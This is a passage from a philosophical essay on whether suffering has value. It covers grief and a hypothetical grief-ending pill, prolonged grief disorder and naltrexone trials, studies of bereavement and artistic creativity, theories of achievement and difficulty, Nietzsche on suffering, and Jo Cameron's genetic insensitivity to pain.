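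He still thinks there is something to regret, and part of it concerns the dead. We like to believe we are important to the people we love, and importance depends partly on what would happen without us. A pitcher whose team plays just as well after he leaves was never as important as he thought. If a widow is soon happy again, and perhaps remarried, her husband seems to have filled a role that somebody else could fill.

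The baseball comparison doesn't really support keeping the pain. A team that loses a great pitcher loses games, and it would have lost something important even if none of the players minded. By the same standard, the husband was important if the widow's life is worse without him. On the pill she would still have nobody to share a private joke with, and she might never find anyone she liked as much. Those losses could be evidence that he mattered even if she felt no pain.

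Moller's other regret concerns the survivors. He suggests that emotions work rather like sense organs that let us perceive how good or bad things are. Someone can know that a death has happened without feeling how bad it is. As evidence, he mentions patients with emotional disorders who lose at gambling games because bad outcomes no longer strike them as bad, and psychopaths, who have normal intelligence but don't seem to grasp that their victims matter. If he is right, resilience is a useful kind of blindness, and the widow would no longer fully understand her own judgement of her loss, even though that judgement is intact.

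This is the best argument against the pill, but the evidence for it comes from people with much broader deficits. The widow would lose one emotion, after feeling it for a month. She could still take pleasure in remembering her husband and get angry when a relative spoke badly of him, and both feelings would help her appreciate what he was worth. The argument is stronger against a pill taken on the day he died, before she had felt anything.

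Moller invents the Super-resilient for readers who don't share his worries. They would walk through fire for their husbands and wives, but when one drops dead in front of them, they shrug and see what is on television. Nearly everyone finds this disturbing, but the Super-resilient lose interest as well as feeling no pain, and their indifference may be what repels us. In *Love and Death: The Problem of Resilience*, Smuts agrees with Moller that blindness to the loss is a genuine concern, but thinks the prospect of no longer caring about the person is what dismays us about getting over a death. The widow's pill is supposed to leave her caring, so she could still visit her husband's grave and tell her grandchildren about him.

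Moller says that quick recovery from grief may be best on balance and still have a cost that we should notice. He doesn't recommend more grief. He also describes the Sub-resilient, who feel a death as deeply after half a century as after half an hour, and nobody wants to be like them.

### Marušić's puzzle

Marušić's mother died suddenly in 2007, at 55. He expected the pain to stay with him for life, but within a few weeks he was living much as before, and soon he hardly grieved at all. That seemed healthy, but he had grieved because she was dead, and she still was. If grief is a response to a reason, it is hard to see how it can be right for the grief to stop while the reason remains.

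The obvious answers don't satisfy Marušić. People say that he had children to look after and a job to do, which shows that it was useful to stop grieving. But usefulness is the wrong kind of reason, just as the comfort of a belief is no evidence that it is true. Martha Nussbaum has a better answer, based on losing her own mother. A mourner gradually stops expecting to telephone the dead person or buy them presents, and comes to see that person's central place in their life as part of the past. Marušić agrees that this explains something. But his love didn't fade as fast as his grief, and it seemed to him a further reason to grieve that his mother no longer had a central part in his life and had missed the birth of her grandchildren.

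Marušić also considers the idea that grief is a healing process or a kind of work that ends when complete. Pulling up all the weeds removes a gardener's reason for weeding, but the death that gave a mourner reason to grieve remains after the grieving is finished. And if grief were simply an injury, mourners would look forward to its end, whereas many dread it. He borrows an example from Proust, who wrote that the pain of losing people seems worse when we foresee that one day we won't feel it. Marušić concludes that reasons for grief do expire, but that mourners can't understand why. They can attend to the person they lost or to their own recovery, but they can't bring both into focus together, which he calls double vision.

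One possible answer to the puzzle is that mourners grieve for lost possibilities, such as a holiday or an old age together, which they discover one at a time, so they have less to grieve for as the discoveries run out. This seems true of a widow's loss of her marriage, but it leaves out her husband's own loss, since he has been deprived of his future however well she has adjusted.

The puzzle makes it harder to object to the pill. The widow can't complain that it would end her grief for no good reason, because on Marušić's account grief also ends that way naturally. He says he still loved his mother many years after he stopped grieving for her, which is evidence that grief is not an essential part of love. The pill would just end the widow's grief sooner. She could reasonably want to go through the early months because only then will she feel her husband's absence so strongly, but that is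 a more modest claim than saying that love requires grief.

### Does grief have to hurt?

Some sadness involves no suffering. Years after a death, a person may cry over a photograph and not want anyone to interrupt. The feeling isn't pleasant, but the person doesn't mind it, and it is a perfectly fitting response to the photograph. Any ban on suffering would still allow this kind of sadness, however intense it was.

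New grief is partly like this. A mourner usually wishes most for the dead person to be alive, which is different from wishing for the grief to stop. But at their worst moments, many mourners wish for both. Marušić admits that people look forward to the end of the pain. The widow can therefore suffer badly, want the suffering to stop and still refuse the pill.

Perhaps sadness she didn't mind would be enough. Brady would presumably object that it was too mild, as he does about mild remorse for a terrible wrong. A woman who felt only wistful on the night her husband died would seem not to have grasped what had happened. But it doesn't follow that the pain has to be as great as the loss. If it did have to be, only the Sub-resilient would respond correctly, and Marušić, whose grief had faded by about Christmas 2007, would have been responding wrongly ever since. Fittingness seems to allow a wide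 range of grief, and to rule out little besides indifference and grief that never eases.

More pain also doesn't always bring a clearer view of the loss. Disbelief and emotional numbness are common in severe grief, and someone who can't believe that her husband is dead has not taken in her loss. If Moller is right that feeling helps people see what they have lost, some amount of feeling must help most, and the worst grief may far exceed it.

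This matters because the suffering ban wouldn't end grief, as the pill does. It would only put a ceiling on it. Suppose that the widow's grief starts at a strength of 10 and halves every two months, so that after *t* months it is

10 × 2^(−*t*/2).

After six months it would be 1.25, and that is roughly where Menand's pill would put her at once. A legal limit of 6 would affect her only until

*t* = 2 × log₂(10 ÷ 6) ≈ 1.5 months.

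The legal limit would cap the widow's grief for about six weeks, and after that she would grieve as she would have anyway. Real grief comes in waves, so the limit might also affect a bad hour on an anniversary. Still, most of what she values about grieving would survive a limit set this high. She would lose the chance to be overwhelmed, and some people think a great love ought to be able to overwhelm them.

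### When doctors treat grief

Doctors already treat some grief as an illness. The American Psychiatric Association added prolonged grief disorder to its diagnostic manual in 2022. Eisma (2023), in *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR*, sets out the criteria. For an adult, the death must have happened at least 12 months ago. The person must have yearned intensely for the dead person, or been preoccupied with them, nearly every day for the past month. They must also have at least three of eight further symptoms:

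- a feeling that part of oneself has died
- marked disbelief about the death
- avoidance of reminders of it
- intense emotional pain
- difficulty returning to relationships and activities
- emotional numbness
- a sense that life is meaningless
- intense loneliness

The grief must cause significant distress or impairment, clearly exceed the norms of the person's culture or religion, and not be better explained by another disorder such as depression. The World Health Organization's version requires only six months of grief. Estimates of the share of bereaved people with the disorder range from about 3% to 10%.

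Eisma accepts that many of these people need help but doubts that anyone can say where normal grief ends. Two statistical studies suggest that severe grief differs from ordinary grief only in degree, so any cut-off is arbitrary. Severe grief is also common after some losses. One meta-analysis estimated that 49% of people bereaved by unnatural deaths have pathological grief, and in a Swedish survey about a third of parents who had lost a child to cancer probably had the disorder.

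A legislator who had to set a limit for grief would have the same difficulty. A ban on intense suffering would also apply from the first night, whereas doctors wait a year to make the diagnosis because they expect grief to be intense at first. A single limit for everyone would most restrict people like those parents, whose intense grief is as fitting as grief can be.

No real drug does what the widow's pill does, but researchers have tried to test one that might relieve prolonged grief. Doctors prescribe naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors, for alcohol and opioid dependence. *Naltrexone treatment for prolonged grief disorder* (Gang, Kocsis and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people with the disorder are in effect addicted to the person who died, with memories of that person acting as a reward and yearning as a kind of craving. The researchers planned to give 48 volunteers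 either naltrexone or a placebo daily for eight weeks. Earlier studies had found that the drug makes people feel less connected to those closest to them, and the researchers expected this effect to help.

Critics objected to this. *Impairing Social Connectedness* (2023) argues that the treatment demeans the bond with the dead and cuts mourners off from people who could support them. Kara Thieleman, a grief researcher at Arizona State University, told Habib there was "absolutely no reason" to think the drug would affect only the relationship with the person who died. Gang and his colleagues had at least planned to measure closeness to the living as well as to the dead.

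Nobody knows who is right, because the trial didn't find enough volunteers. The registry entry for *Naltrexone Treatment for Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* lists nine participants and gives low recruitment as the reason for stopping. According to a fuller copy of the record on the website Syfrah, the researchers could present only descriptive statistics. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Naltrexone for Prolonged Grief Disorder (NPGD)* shows that a second trial, at Texas Tech University, ended with seven participants. Enrollment may have been low because mourners don't want such a drug, but the trials also excluded many people, including anyone who had recently started therapy.

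Talking treatments have done better. *Complicated Grief* (Modesto-Lowe and Kaur, 2025) reports that in randomised trials, cognitive behavioural therapy focused on grief reduced the symptoms of the disorder. Therapists help patients face reminders they have been avoiding and return to activities they care about. Patients keep a bond with the dead person, but one that lets them live without that person. Marney Thompson, who runs a hospice bereavement service in British Columbia, told Habib that the aim is to learn to live with grief, not to cure it.

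Not all the objections to naltrexone apply to the widow's pill, which doesn't affect her love. But they suggest that grief and love may be hard to separate. If yearning and affection depend on the same process in the brain, a drug that reduced one might reduce the other, and so might a change to a digital mind. Smuts's reason for refusing would then be a very good reason for the widow to refuse the pill.

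### Treating a mourner who refuses

With climbing, rituals and fasting, a government could enforce a suffering ban by stopping the activity. It could call the digital climber down or tell the digital pilgrim to take out the hooks. A digital widow isn't doing anything an official could stop. Her husband is already dead, so the only way to bring her below the limit is to change what she feels.

Present-day medicine does not force anyone to have their grief removed. The volunteers in the naltrexone trial had to give written consent and could leave whenever they liked, and the dispute over prolonged grief disorder is about whom to offer treatment. Pearce would not force the removal of grief on anyone either. Vinding and Tomasik, whose arguments come closest to supporting a ban, are most concerned about people who would stop their suffering if they could, which does not describe a widow who has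 the pill on her bedside table and chooses not to take it even on the worst nights.

Someone in favour of compulsion could say that her refusal is a symptom. If grief is an addiction, she is like a drinker who turns down treatment because of the drink. This is partly plausible, since intense grief can make recovery feel like a betrayal, and the same person may be glad months later to have recovered. But the addiction theory is largely untested, and its supporters apply it to a minority of mourners who are still disabled by grief after a year. It gives no reason to overrule a woman in her first month who understands the offer and says no. If she became suicidal, the danger to her life would give doctors a reason to step in, but that reason would not extend to other mourners.

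A government could avoid forcing treatment on individual mourners by building the limit into every digital mind from the start. No official would then have to visit the widow, because her grief could never become severe enough to require it. But she still wouldn't have consented to the limit on how much she could grieve for her husband, which would have been set earlier, possibly before she met him.

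## Artistic struggle: does suffering improve the work or the achievement?

A composer who has just lost her husband might turn down a pill for grief because she wants the grief for her music. Many people believe that great art comes from misery, and van Gogh is the usual example. They may mean that suffering makes the art better, or that an artist who suffered has achieved more than one who made something equally good in comfort. Economists and psychologists have tested the first claim. They can't test the second, because it is a judgment about what makes an achievement great.

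### Sad letters and important works

Some of the best evidence that suffering improves art comes from composers' letters. In *How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?*, the economist Borowiecki (2017) used a computer program to count the emotional words in 1,432 letters by Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt. Negative words such as "grief" and "nervous" made up about 1% of the text, and positive words were about five times as common. The composers used more negative words when they were ill and fewer when they were on tour, so the count seems to reflect their mood. Borowiecki then counted how many compositions from each year a reference book treats as important.

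In a simple comparison that allowed for age, marriage, illness and similar factors, the composers wrote hardly any more important works when their letters were gloomy. But this comparison can mislead, because composing also affects mood. A success may cheer a composer up, and finishing a piece may be a letdown. Hyperallergic's *Suffering From "Creative Hangover"?* describes a study in which 355 adults kept diaries for 13 days. The professional artists tended to feel bad the morning after their most productive days.

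To get round this problem, Borowiecki looked at what followed the sudden deaths of close relatives. A composer doesn't bring on such a death by writing too much or too little music, so a change in output afterwards is more likely to be an effect of the death. There were twelve deaths, four of them of Mozart's infant children. A death raised the share of negative words by 0.865 percentage points, which almost doubled it. Borowiecki estimates that a rise of one full point leads to 2.537 more important works a year. A death therefore added about

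0.865 × 2.537 ≈ 2.2

important works, when the average was about four a year.

Borowiecki names sadness as the main emotion behind the extra works, but his figures can't show this. He repeated the calculation separately for sadness, anger and anxiety. A death raised them by 0.299, 0.180 and 0.155 points respectively, and the estimated gains per point were 7.329, 12.22 and 14.18 works. Multiplying each rise by its gain per point gives 2.2 works for all three emotions. In each calculation, he attributes the whole increase after a death to one emotion, and sadness appears strongest only because deaths changed it most reliably.

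The method also assumes that a death affects composing only through the composer's feelings. Borowiecki found no sign that money explained the result, but deaths change lives in other ways too. When Beethoven's brother died in 1815, Beethoven began a years-long fight for custody of his nephew. Twelve deaths is also a very small sample. Four of them were in Mozart's family between late 1786 and the end of 1789, when he wrote *Don Giovanni* and his last three symphonies, and he might have written those anyway.

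### Paintings from the year after a death

Graddy and Lieberman got a very different result for painters in *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity*. They recorded when 33 French and 15 American artists lost relatives and close friends, and collected more than 12,000 prices for the artists' paintings. They found no evidence that a death made an artist more creative, and some evidence that paintings made in the following year sold for less. *Tortured artists torture their wallet* (2017), a press release from the study's publisher, INFORMS, puts the drop at about 35%.

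It made no significant difference whether the artist had lost a parent, a sibling or a friend, and prices typically recovered after the year was over. (The duration is less certain than that sounds, since Graddy's earlier discussion paper of the same title reported a fall of more than a third over two years.)

Price is a crude measure of quality, because people who buy paintings at auction may avoid gloomy ones. But Graddy and Lieberman also checked the collections of five major museums, whose curators are presumably less put off by gloom, and those museums were less likely to own paintings from the year after a death. Hyperallergic's *"Tortured" Artists Are Actually Less Creative, Study Suggests* points out that the artists were all Western and nearly all men, and that biographers don't record every death.

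Both results could be right, because Borowiecki counted important works while Graddy and Lieberman valued each painting. Suppose an artist normally makes ten works a year, four of them important, and in mourning makes twenty, six of them important. The number of important works rises, but their share falls from 40% to 30%, and the average work is worse. It seems at least as likely that Borowiecki's result is a fluke, since it comes from three unusual lives. The study of painters covers only 48 artists, but I would need a strong reason to prefer the smaller sample.

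### Mood in the laboratory

Unlike historians, experimenters can put people into a mood at random. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (Baas, De Dreu and Nijstad, 2008) combined 102 results. People in a good mood were slightly more creative than people in a neutral one (*r* = 0.15). People in a bad mood did about as well as people in a neutral one (*r* = −0.03), and the difference between good and bad moods was not significant either. Even the effect of a good mood was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in creativity (0.15² = 0.0225).

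The same three psychologists argue in *Hedonic tone and activation in the mood-creativity link* (2008) that a mood's effect on creativity depends more on whether it rouses people than on whether it is pleasant. Anger can help because angry people keep at a problem. This gives only a little support to defenders of the tortured artist, since sadness, the emotion Borowiecki links most strongly to creativity, usually makes people less active.

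Participants in these experiments typically watch something like a sad film clip, then do a short task such as thinking of new uses for a brick. It would be unethical to inflict a bereavement on volunteers to study its effect on their art. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a mild bad mood does little for everyday inventiveness, but they tell us little about how years of grief affect a great composer.

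### The artists nobody studies

Famous artists are a biased sample because they are the ones who kept working. Suppose 1,000 young artists lose somebody close to them and another 1,000 don't. Twenty in each group become famous, but grief makes 300 of the bereaved give up art. A historian who studies only the forty famous artists will find that half were bereaved, and may conclude that bereavement does artists no harm.

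Borowiecki's choice of composers is an extreme case of this problem. He needed people whose letters cover their whole lives and are available electronically, which left him with three of the most celebrated musicians in history. He also counted only works that have lasted. Comparing each composer with himself at other times removes some differences between people, but it gives no information about those who stopped composing. Graddy and Lieberman's painters were successful too. The bias probably hides some of the damage in their study, because painters too unhappy to work produced no pictures to sell at lower prices.

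Suffering could also make artists more famous without making their art better. A sad life makes a good story, and Borowiecki notes that biographers have a motive to dwell on the dramatic parts. But in Getty's *The Link Between Creativity and Mental Illness*, the psychiatry professor Kay Redfield Jamison says there may be "a real element of truth" in the idea of the mad genius, and she finds that mood disorders are more common among artists and writers than in the general population. Borowiecki cites the psychologist Dean Simonton's suggestion that creative people are generally in better mental health than others, and that only the most eminent are at special risk. Neither claim shows that illness improves the work. People with mood disorders might be drawn to art, or the insecurity of an artist's life might make people ill.

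Pacific Standard's *Contrary to Cliché, Misery May Inhibit Creativity* quotes Graddy and Lieberman on one possible exception. People with a reputation for genius were more likely than others to have lost a parent when young, and that loss might provoke self-examination that leads to original work. If so, this is still weak support for chosen suffering, since children don't choose to lose a parent.

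Even if grief did improve music, it would be a means to better music. If a mourner and a contented man wrote identical quartets, a listener would hear the same notes in both. An abolitionist could then ask whether something else, such as more time or a better teacher, would improve the music as much.

### Smith and Jones

The second claim, about the achievement, holds the quality of the work fixed. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018) recounts an example from Bradford, whose theory traces the value of achievements largely to their difficulty. Two writers, Smith and Jones, produce equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations, but also periods when the writing is enjoyable and goes well. Jones loses his wife, house and dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonising. Bradford thinks Jones has clearly achieved more. Because the books are equally good, she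 concludes that the additional value must come from the additional difficulty.

But on Bradford's theory, misery adds to an achievement only by making the task harder, and Jones's misery might not have made his task harder. If writing had been his one comfort, and he had sat down to it more eagerly after each loss, he might have needed less effort than Smith despite suffering far more. Bradford would then have to say that Jones achieved less.

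People may also be admiring Jones rather than his achievement. Finishing the book took determination, which is a good quality in anybody. That doesn't make it good that he needed so much of it, and no friend of Smith's would burn down Smith's house to improve his achievement.

### William and Judith Shakespeare

Hirji thinks difficulty can make an achievement smaller. She adapts a story from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*, in which Shakespeare has an equally gifted sister, Judith. William goes to grammar school and then to London, where he is free to write. Judith does housework, and her family marries her off young. She learns what she can from her brother's books and scribbles sonnets on scraps of paper. Her sonnets are middling, while William writes some of the greatest works in the language.

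If Judith has to try harder than William, her achievement has more of the value essential to achievements than his, on Bradford's theory. In this respect, it is even worth more than the superb poetry she would have written with his advantages. Hirji finds this hard to accept, especially from a theory on which a good life consists in developing one's abilities, since Judith never got to develop hers.

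Bradford can reply that William's achievement may seem greater because of his work's literary value. She allows that literary value can add to an achievement's overall value, though not to its essential value. She can also insist that it was remarkable for Judith to write anything at all.

So Hirji changes the case and lets brother and sister make exactly the same effort. William spends his on drafting and revising, while Judith spends much of hers finding an hour to write and persuading herself that writing isn't silly for a woman. Because only his obstacles are part of writing, Hirji concludes that William has achieved something as a poet, while Judith's achievement is mostly psychological. A cellist with a faulty instrument is in a position like Judith's, since coping with the instrument is impressive but keeps the audience from hearing how well she can play.

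Most of Jones's troubles are like Judith's. Overcoming widowhood and homelessness shows strength of will more than literary talent, because they are not problems in the art of fiction. Bradford's story also supposes that Jones's novel turns out as good as Smith's, which hides the harm such troubles usually do to a writer's work. In real life Jones would probably have written a worse book, or none.

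Hirji also disputes Bradford's low rating of the virtuoso violinist's effortless performance. She argues that the violinist would feel no pride in playing a beginner's tune easily, but would rightly be proud of playing a very difficult piece easily after months of practice, partly because it was easy. If the violinist injured a wrist just before the concert, the training would be complete but something would still be missing, which counts against the reply Bradford might make that the pride belongs to the years of training. Hirji compares this to Aristotle's view that a person who does the right thing gladly is better than one who has to fight the temptation not to.

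This seems right about skill, though it doesn't make effort worthless. Hirji suggests judging achievements by the ability they exercise, so Judith can do badly as a poet but still excel in determination. On that view, agony can give someone a chance to exercise willpower, but it never makes them a good poet.

### How hard it would be for everyone else

Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, agrees with Bradford that difficulty makes achievements valuable, but he measures difficulty by how much effort the task would take an average person among those who do that kind of thing, rather than by the effort of the person who did it. There need not be a real contest. A philosopher who writes a groundbreaking book has done something difficult if the average philosopher would have found it unusually hard to write.

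To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose an ordinary novel takes its author 50 units of effort, and an average novelist would need 80 to write the book that Smith and Jones each wrote. A third novelist writes an equally good book easily.

| Novelist | Own effort | Own effort above 50 (Bradford) | Average novelist's effort above 50 (Dunkle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 60 | 10 | 30 |
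| Jones | 100 | 50 | 30 |
| The novelist who writes with ease | 20 | none | 30 |

On Dunkle's measure all three have achieved the same, and Jones gets nothing extra for his agony.

One of Dunkle's examples tests the effect of suffering almost in isolation. A scholar injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under the skin before writing an essay. If achievement depends on a person's own effort, the injection makes the essay a greater achievement, which is absurd. On Dunkle's account the injection shouldn't matter, because the essay is no harder for other people to write. But this depends on how the task is described. Writing an essay with burning skin would be hard for anyone, and someone who values endurance could call that the achievement. The same problem arises in deciding whether to compare Judith with all poets or only with poets who had no education and no free time.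 Dunkle needs a principled way to choose the comparison group, and the choice will settle many of the disputed cases.

He also distinguishes effort from pain. He observes that the strain of writing is nothing like a headache, and that an artist may agree that a work took great effort but deny that making it was painful. He doubts that an artist would always choose an easier project over a harder one, even if both brought the same money and praise. If he is right, artists can want difficulty without wanting to suffer.

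### Nietzsche on greatness

Nietzsche went further than any of these philosophers. He thought it crazy to want to abolish suffering, and wrote that it "has been the sole cause of every enhancement in humanity so far". Janaway (2025), in *Nietzsche's perspectives on suffering*, argues that Nietzsche thought suffering feels bad but has no fixed value, and that whether an episode is good or bad depends on its place in a person's life. On this reading, Nietzsche did not simply reverse the usual view and call suffering good. He wrote with dismay, for example, about the guilt that he thought Christianity had inflicted on believers.

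Brady and the philosopher Derek Parfit take Nietzsche to be saying that suffering causes greatness. They reply, as an abolitionist would, that it can do so and still be bad in itself. The historical claim that suffering is the *only* cause of greatness is hard to believe. Alexander Fleming, for example, discovered penicillin on a dish he had left in his laboratory when he went on holiday.

On Bernard Reginster's more interesting interpretation, Nietzsche believed that people want to overcome resistance, so they must also want resistance to overcome. On this view, a great work is great partly because it was hard to do, and removing the resistance would make it less great. Reginster calls the experience of resistance suffering. Janaway objects that a person absorbed in a difficult puzzle is probably having a good time, and that someone waiting at a red light is hardly suffering. He adds that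 the worst suffering mostly comes to people who didn't want it and weren't trying to achieve anything. Nietzsche didn't seek out his blinding headaches as a challenge. Without the word "suffering", Reginster's interpretation is close to Bradford's view that difficulty is valuable, and difficulty need not be painful.

Patrick Hassan, who builds on Reginster, says that suffering can become good by forming part of a good whole. Janaway compares it to a vivid yellow brushstroke that improves a van Gogh and would ruin a Vermeer. This is a stronger claim than the usual idea of an organic unity, in which the bad part stays bad. In the earlier example, the driver's remorse counted as −4, and the way it answered to the harm added 7. Hassan could instead count the remorse itself as +3, so that with the apology and payment, worth 10, the total would still be

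10 + 3 = 13.

Both sides would therefore refuse a pill that removed the remorse. They disagree about whether the driver has any reason to regret that the remorse hurts.

Nietzsche also thought that people can give suffering a meaning afterwards. He wrote that his illness had made him deeper and more questioning, and he was almost tempted to wonder whether he could have done without it. Janaway imagines the same illness, just as painful, leading to self-pity and the end of Nietzsche's career, in which case it would have been a plain misfortune. Janaway accepts the troubling consequence that even an assault or a paralysing accident could count as a good thing in someone's life if it was a necessary part of their later growth.

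That may be a healthy way to look back, but it is a bad reason to suffer in future. A woman may be glad of her unhappy first marriage because without it she would never have met her second husband, and still advise her daughter against an unhappy marriage. Nobody knows beforehand which illnesses will prove worthwhile, and people whose illnesses destroyed them seldom publish accounts of them. Giving past suffering a meaning can make it easier to accept, but someone with nothing terrible to accept doesn't need that meaning.

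### Art about suffering

Suffering gives artists something to write about, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio told Getty that the suffering in mood disorders "may well stimulate creative endeavors". But artists can also portray ordeals they haven't been through. Stephen Crane was born six years after the American Civil War ended and had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a frightened soldier in that war. Some veterans assumed that he had fought in it. Crane said he had learned about the rage of conflict on the football field.

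Crane had never been under fire, but he had been afraid and exhausted, and could imagine battle from that. David Hume thought that someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could imagine the missing shade. A person who had never suffered at all would have a harder task, like a blind person trying to imagine blue. The ban on intense suffering would leave digital artists somewhere in between, able to draw on ordinary sadness and fear but with no experience of the extremes.

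It is hard to say how well artists who have known only ordinary sadness could imagine agony. Agony may differ in kind from discomfort, as Simone Weil thought affliction did, in which case no amount of ordinary sadness would be enough to imagine it from. But having suffered doesn't guarantee understanding either. The climbers whose accounts Loewenstein read could not convey the cold once they were warm again. An artist also has to find the words or the notes, and most people who have been in agony can't do that.

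Testimony is the clearest case of work that requires the artist to have suffered. In 1995 a Swiss writer calling himself Binjamin Wilkomirski published *Fragments*, an account of his childhood in Nazi concentration camps. Critics admired it until a journalist revealed in 1998 that he had spent the war in Switzerland. The text had not changed, but the book was now worthless as testimony. By the removal test, then, the value of testimony does depend on the suffering. That is no reason to want the suffering, because the point of testifying to an atrocity is that it should never have happened.

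Audiences need less experience of suffering than artists do. Teenagers who have never lost anyone cry at *King Lear*, though they may see more in it at sixty. A digital audience that had never felt intense grief might always watch the play as the teenagers do. An abolitionist can accept that this would be a loss but deny that it matters much. Readers who had lived through a plague would understand the *Decameron* better, but nobody thinks that is a reason to bring back the plague. The abolitionist can add that artists who felt no pain would still know good work from bad. With Pearce's gradients of bliss, a poet would enjoy a clumsy line less than a good one, and would cut it for that reason.

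The reply is strongest if everyone has stopped suffering, because understanding agony would then matter only for history and old plays. But under the suffering ban, humans would still get cancer and lose their children. A digital novelist who wrote about them, or a digital friend who sat with them, would have a practical reason to understand their suffering, and might have to rely on their accounts of it.

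## Jo Cameron: a life with almost no pain or anxiety

Jo Cameron, a retired teacher who lives near Loch Ness in Scotland, reached her seventies with hardly any pain or anxiety, although neither she nor anyone else has yet lived on gradients of bliss. If a good life required intense suffering, hers should be missing something.

### Surgery with only paracetamol afterwards

Cameron came to doctors' attention at 66, when surgeons in Inverness removed a small bone at the base of her thumb. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) reports that she had a general anaesthetic and a nerve block for the operation. Most patients are in serious pain once the block wears off. Cameron had one dose of paracetamol and rated her pain at 0 out of 10 until she went home the next day.

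Jo Cameron's anaesthetist, Devjit Srivastava, asked about her past and found that feeling little or no pain was normal for her. She had broken a wrist without pain, and she often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn. She compared childbirth to "a tickle". A year earlier surgeons had replaced one of her hips, which, according to SBS's *At 71, Jo has never felt pain or anxiety*, had degenerated badly before she realised anything was wrong.

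At 70, Cameron scored zero on two standard questionnaires, one about anxiety and one about depression. These cover only the previous two weeks, but she also said that she never panicked, even in a recent road accident, and couldn't remember ever feeling depressed or scared. A score of zero means only that she had no symptoms, but Cameron also says she is "very happy."

### FAAH, FAAH-OUT and anandamide

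The human body makes a substance called anandamide, which dampens pain and affects mood and memory. It acts on the same receptors as cannabis. An enzyme called FAAH breaks anandamide down, so a person with less working FAAH has more of it.

Cameron has two genetic changes that reduce FAAH. One is a common variant of the FAAH gene. The other is a rare deletion of about 8,000 letters of DNA in one copy of a neighbouring gene, FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 2.0 picomoles of anandamide per millilitre, about 70% more than the average of 1.2 in four other people.

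The common variant can't explain her condition by itself. It accounts for about 26% of all copies of the gene, and everyone has two copies, so the share of people with at least one is roughly

1 − 0.74² ≈ 0.45.

Jo Cameron has two relevant genetic changes, a deletion in FAAH-OUT and a common variant in the FAAH gene. Nearly half of people carry the variant and still need painkillers. Her son has the deletion without the variant, and he is less sensitive to pain than most people but more sensitive than she is. This suggests that the two changes work together, although a mother and son are not much evidence.

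In *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (2023), Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues made the same deletion in human kidney cells, and the activity of the FAAH gene fell by about half. The deleted stretch of DNA seems to help keep FAAH switched on, and without it the cells attach more of the chemical tags that silence the gene.

Researchers grew skin cells from Cameron's arm and compared them with cells from four other women. In Cameron's cells, 797 genes were at least twice as active and 348 were at most half as active. One of the more active genes makes BDNF, a protein that may protect against depression. One of the less active genes makes a protein that removes the body's natural opioids. Both findings fit Cameron well, but with 1,145 altered genes to choose from, a researcher could probably find a few that fit almost anybody. Gene activity in her brain may also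 differ from that in her skin cells.

These genes may not be the whole explanation. Astral Codex Ten's *Profile*, a 2024 article by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, mentions an amateur researcher who searched the UK Biobank, a large medical database, and found a few other people with both genetic changes. None of them was unusually resistant to pain.

Drugs that block FAAH have also had poor results. One failed to relieve knee arthritis. Another killed a volunteer in a 2016 trial and put five more in hospital, though later research attributed the harm to its effects on proteins other than FAAH. Andrei Okorokov, one of the scientists who studied Cameron, points out in Science Friday's *What Can We Learn From A Woman Who Feels No Pain?* (2023) that her FAAH gene is turned down, not off, whereas drug developers tried to block the enzyme completely. A more recent review, *Medical Marijuana and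 Treatment Personalization*, links the common FAAH variant to differences in susceptibility to addiction, obesity and anxiety. Copying Cameron's genes might therefore not give someone her temperament, and might do harm instead.

### People born without pain

Some people are born unable to feel any pain, and their lives are much more dangerous than Cameron's. An article in The Conversation notes that they often injure themselves. As children, they bite their tongues and fingertips, damage their eyes and walk on broken bones. One boy in northern Pakistan performed in the street by pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died in his early teens after jumping off a roof.

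Scientists traced his condition to a gene for Nav1.7, a channel that nerve cells use to signal pain. Drug companies have tried to copy the effect. *CRISPR*, a review of gene editing for anaesthetists, reports that drugs against Nav1.7 have failed, but that silencing the gene in mice reduced their pain without affecting their movement.

People with pain asymbolia notice pain but don't find it unpleasant, so their pain isn't suffering by the definition used for the ban. They are somewhat safer than people who feel no pain, but Alexander asks his readers to imagine having to argue a small child out of touching a hot stove. To protect the child, pain has to create an urge to move as well as signal that something is wrong.

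Pain may not have to last long to protect people, however. Okorokov describes an Italian family who feel the first impact of an injury, but the pain quickly fades. If a second or two of pain is enough, most of the pain that follows an injury is unnecessary. But longer-lasting pain also has uses, such as stopping people from walking on a broken ankle, and it is hard to know how much of it they could safely lose.

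Cameron seems to fall somewhere between feeling no pain and not minding it. She survived childhood, when pain protects people most, and her parents never treated her condition as a problem. She suspects that her father had it too. But pain normally prompts people to get treatment for damage like her worn-out hip and deformed thumb, and she still relies on her husband to tell her when she is bleeding.

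### How gradients of bliss would work

Pearce wants to keep the warning that Cameron lacks. In an interview with Raal (2025), in *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, he represents the range of human feeling today as running from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral. He imagines genetic engineers moving it to between +70 and +100. If *x* is how an experience feels now, one formula that does this is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5*x*.

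Suppose keeping a hand on a hot stove feels like −8 and taking it away feels like 0. After the change, they would feel like 73 and 85. Taking the hand away would still be better, and the gap would have grown from 8 to 12. The same holds for any pair of experiences, so someone who always chose the better one would behave exactly as before.

The exception is a choice between having an experience and having none. Today a patient in agony at −8 would rather be unconscious, which counts as 0, but the same patient at 73 would rather stay awake. This would usually be an improvement, but it means people on gradients of bliss would not make all the choices we make.

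Some everyday behaviour already works this way. People get out of a bath when it becomes less pleasant, well before it is unpleasant, and choose between two restaurants they like. Pearce also wants scientists to study people who are naturally very cheerful but not manic, to learn the advantages and pitfalls of that temperament. These people show that someone can have a high average mood and still be ordinarily competent. But most of them still feel pain when they touch a hot stove, so they don't show that a fall in pleasure could replace pain.

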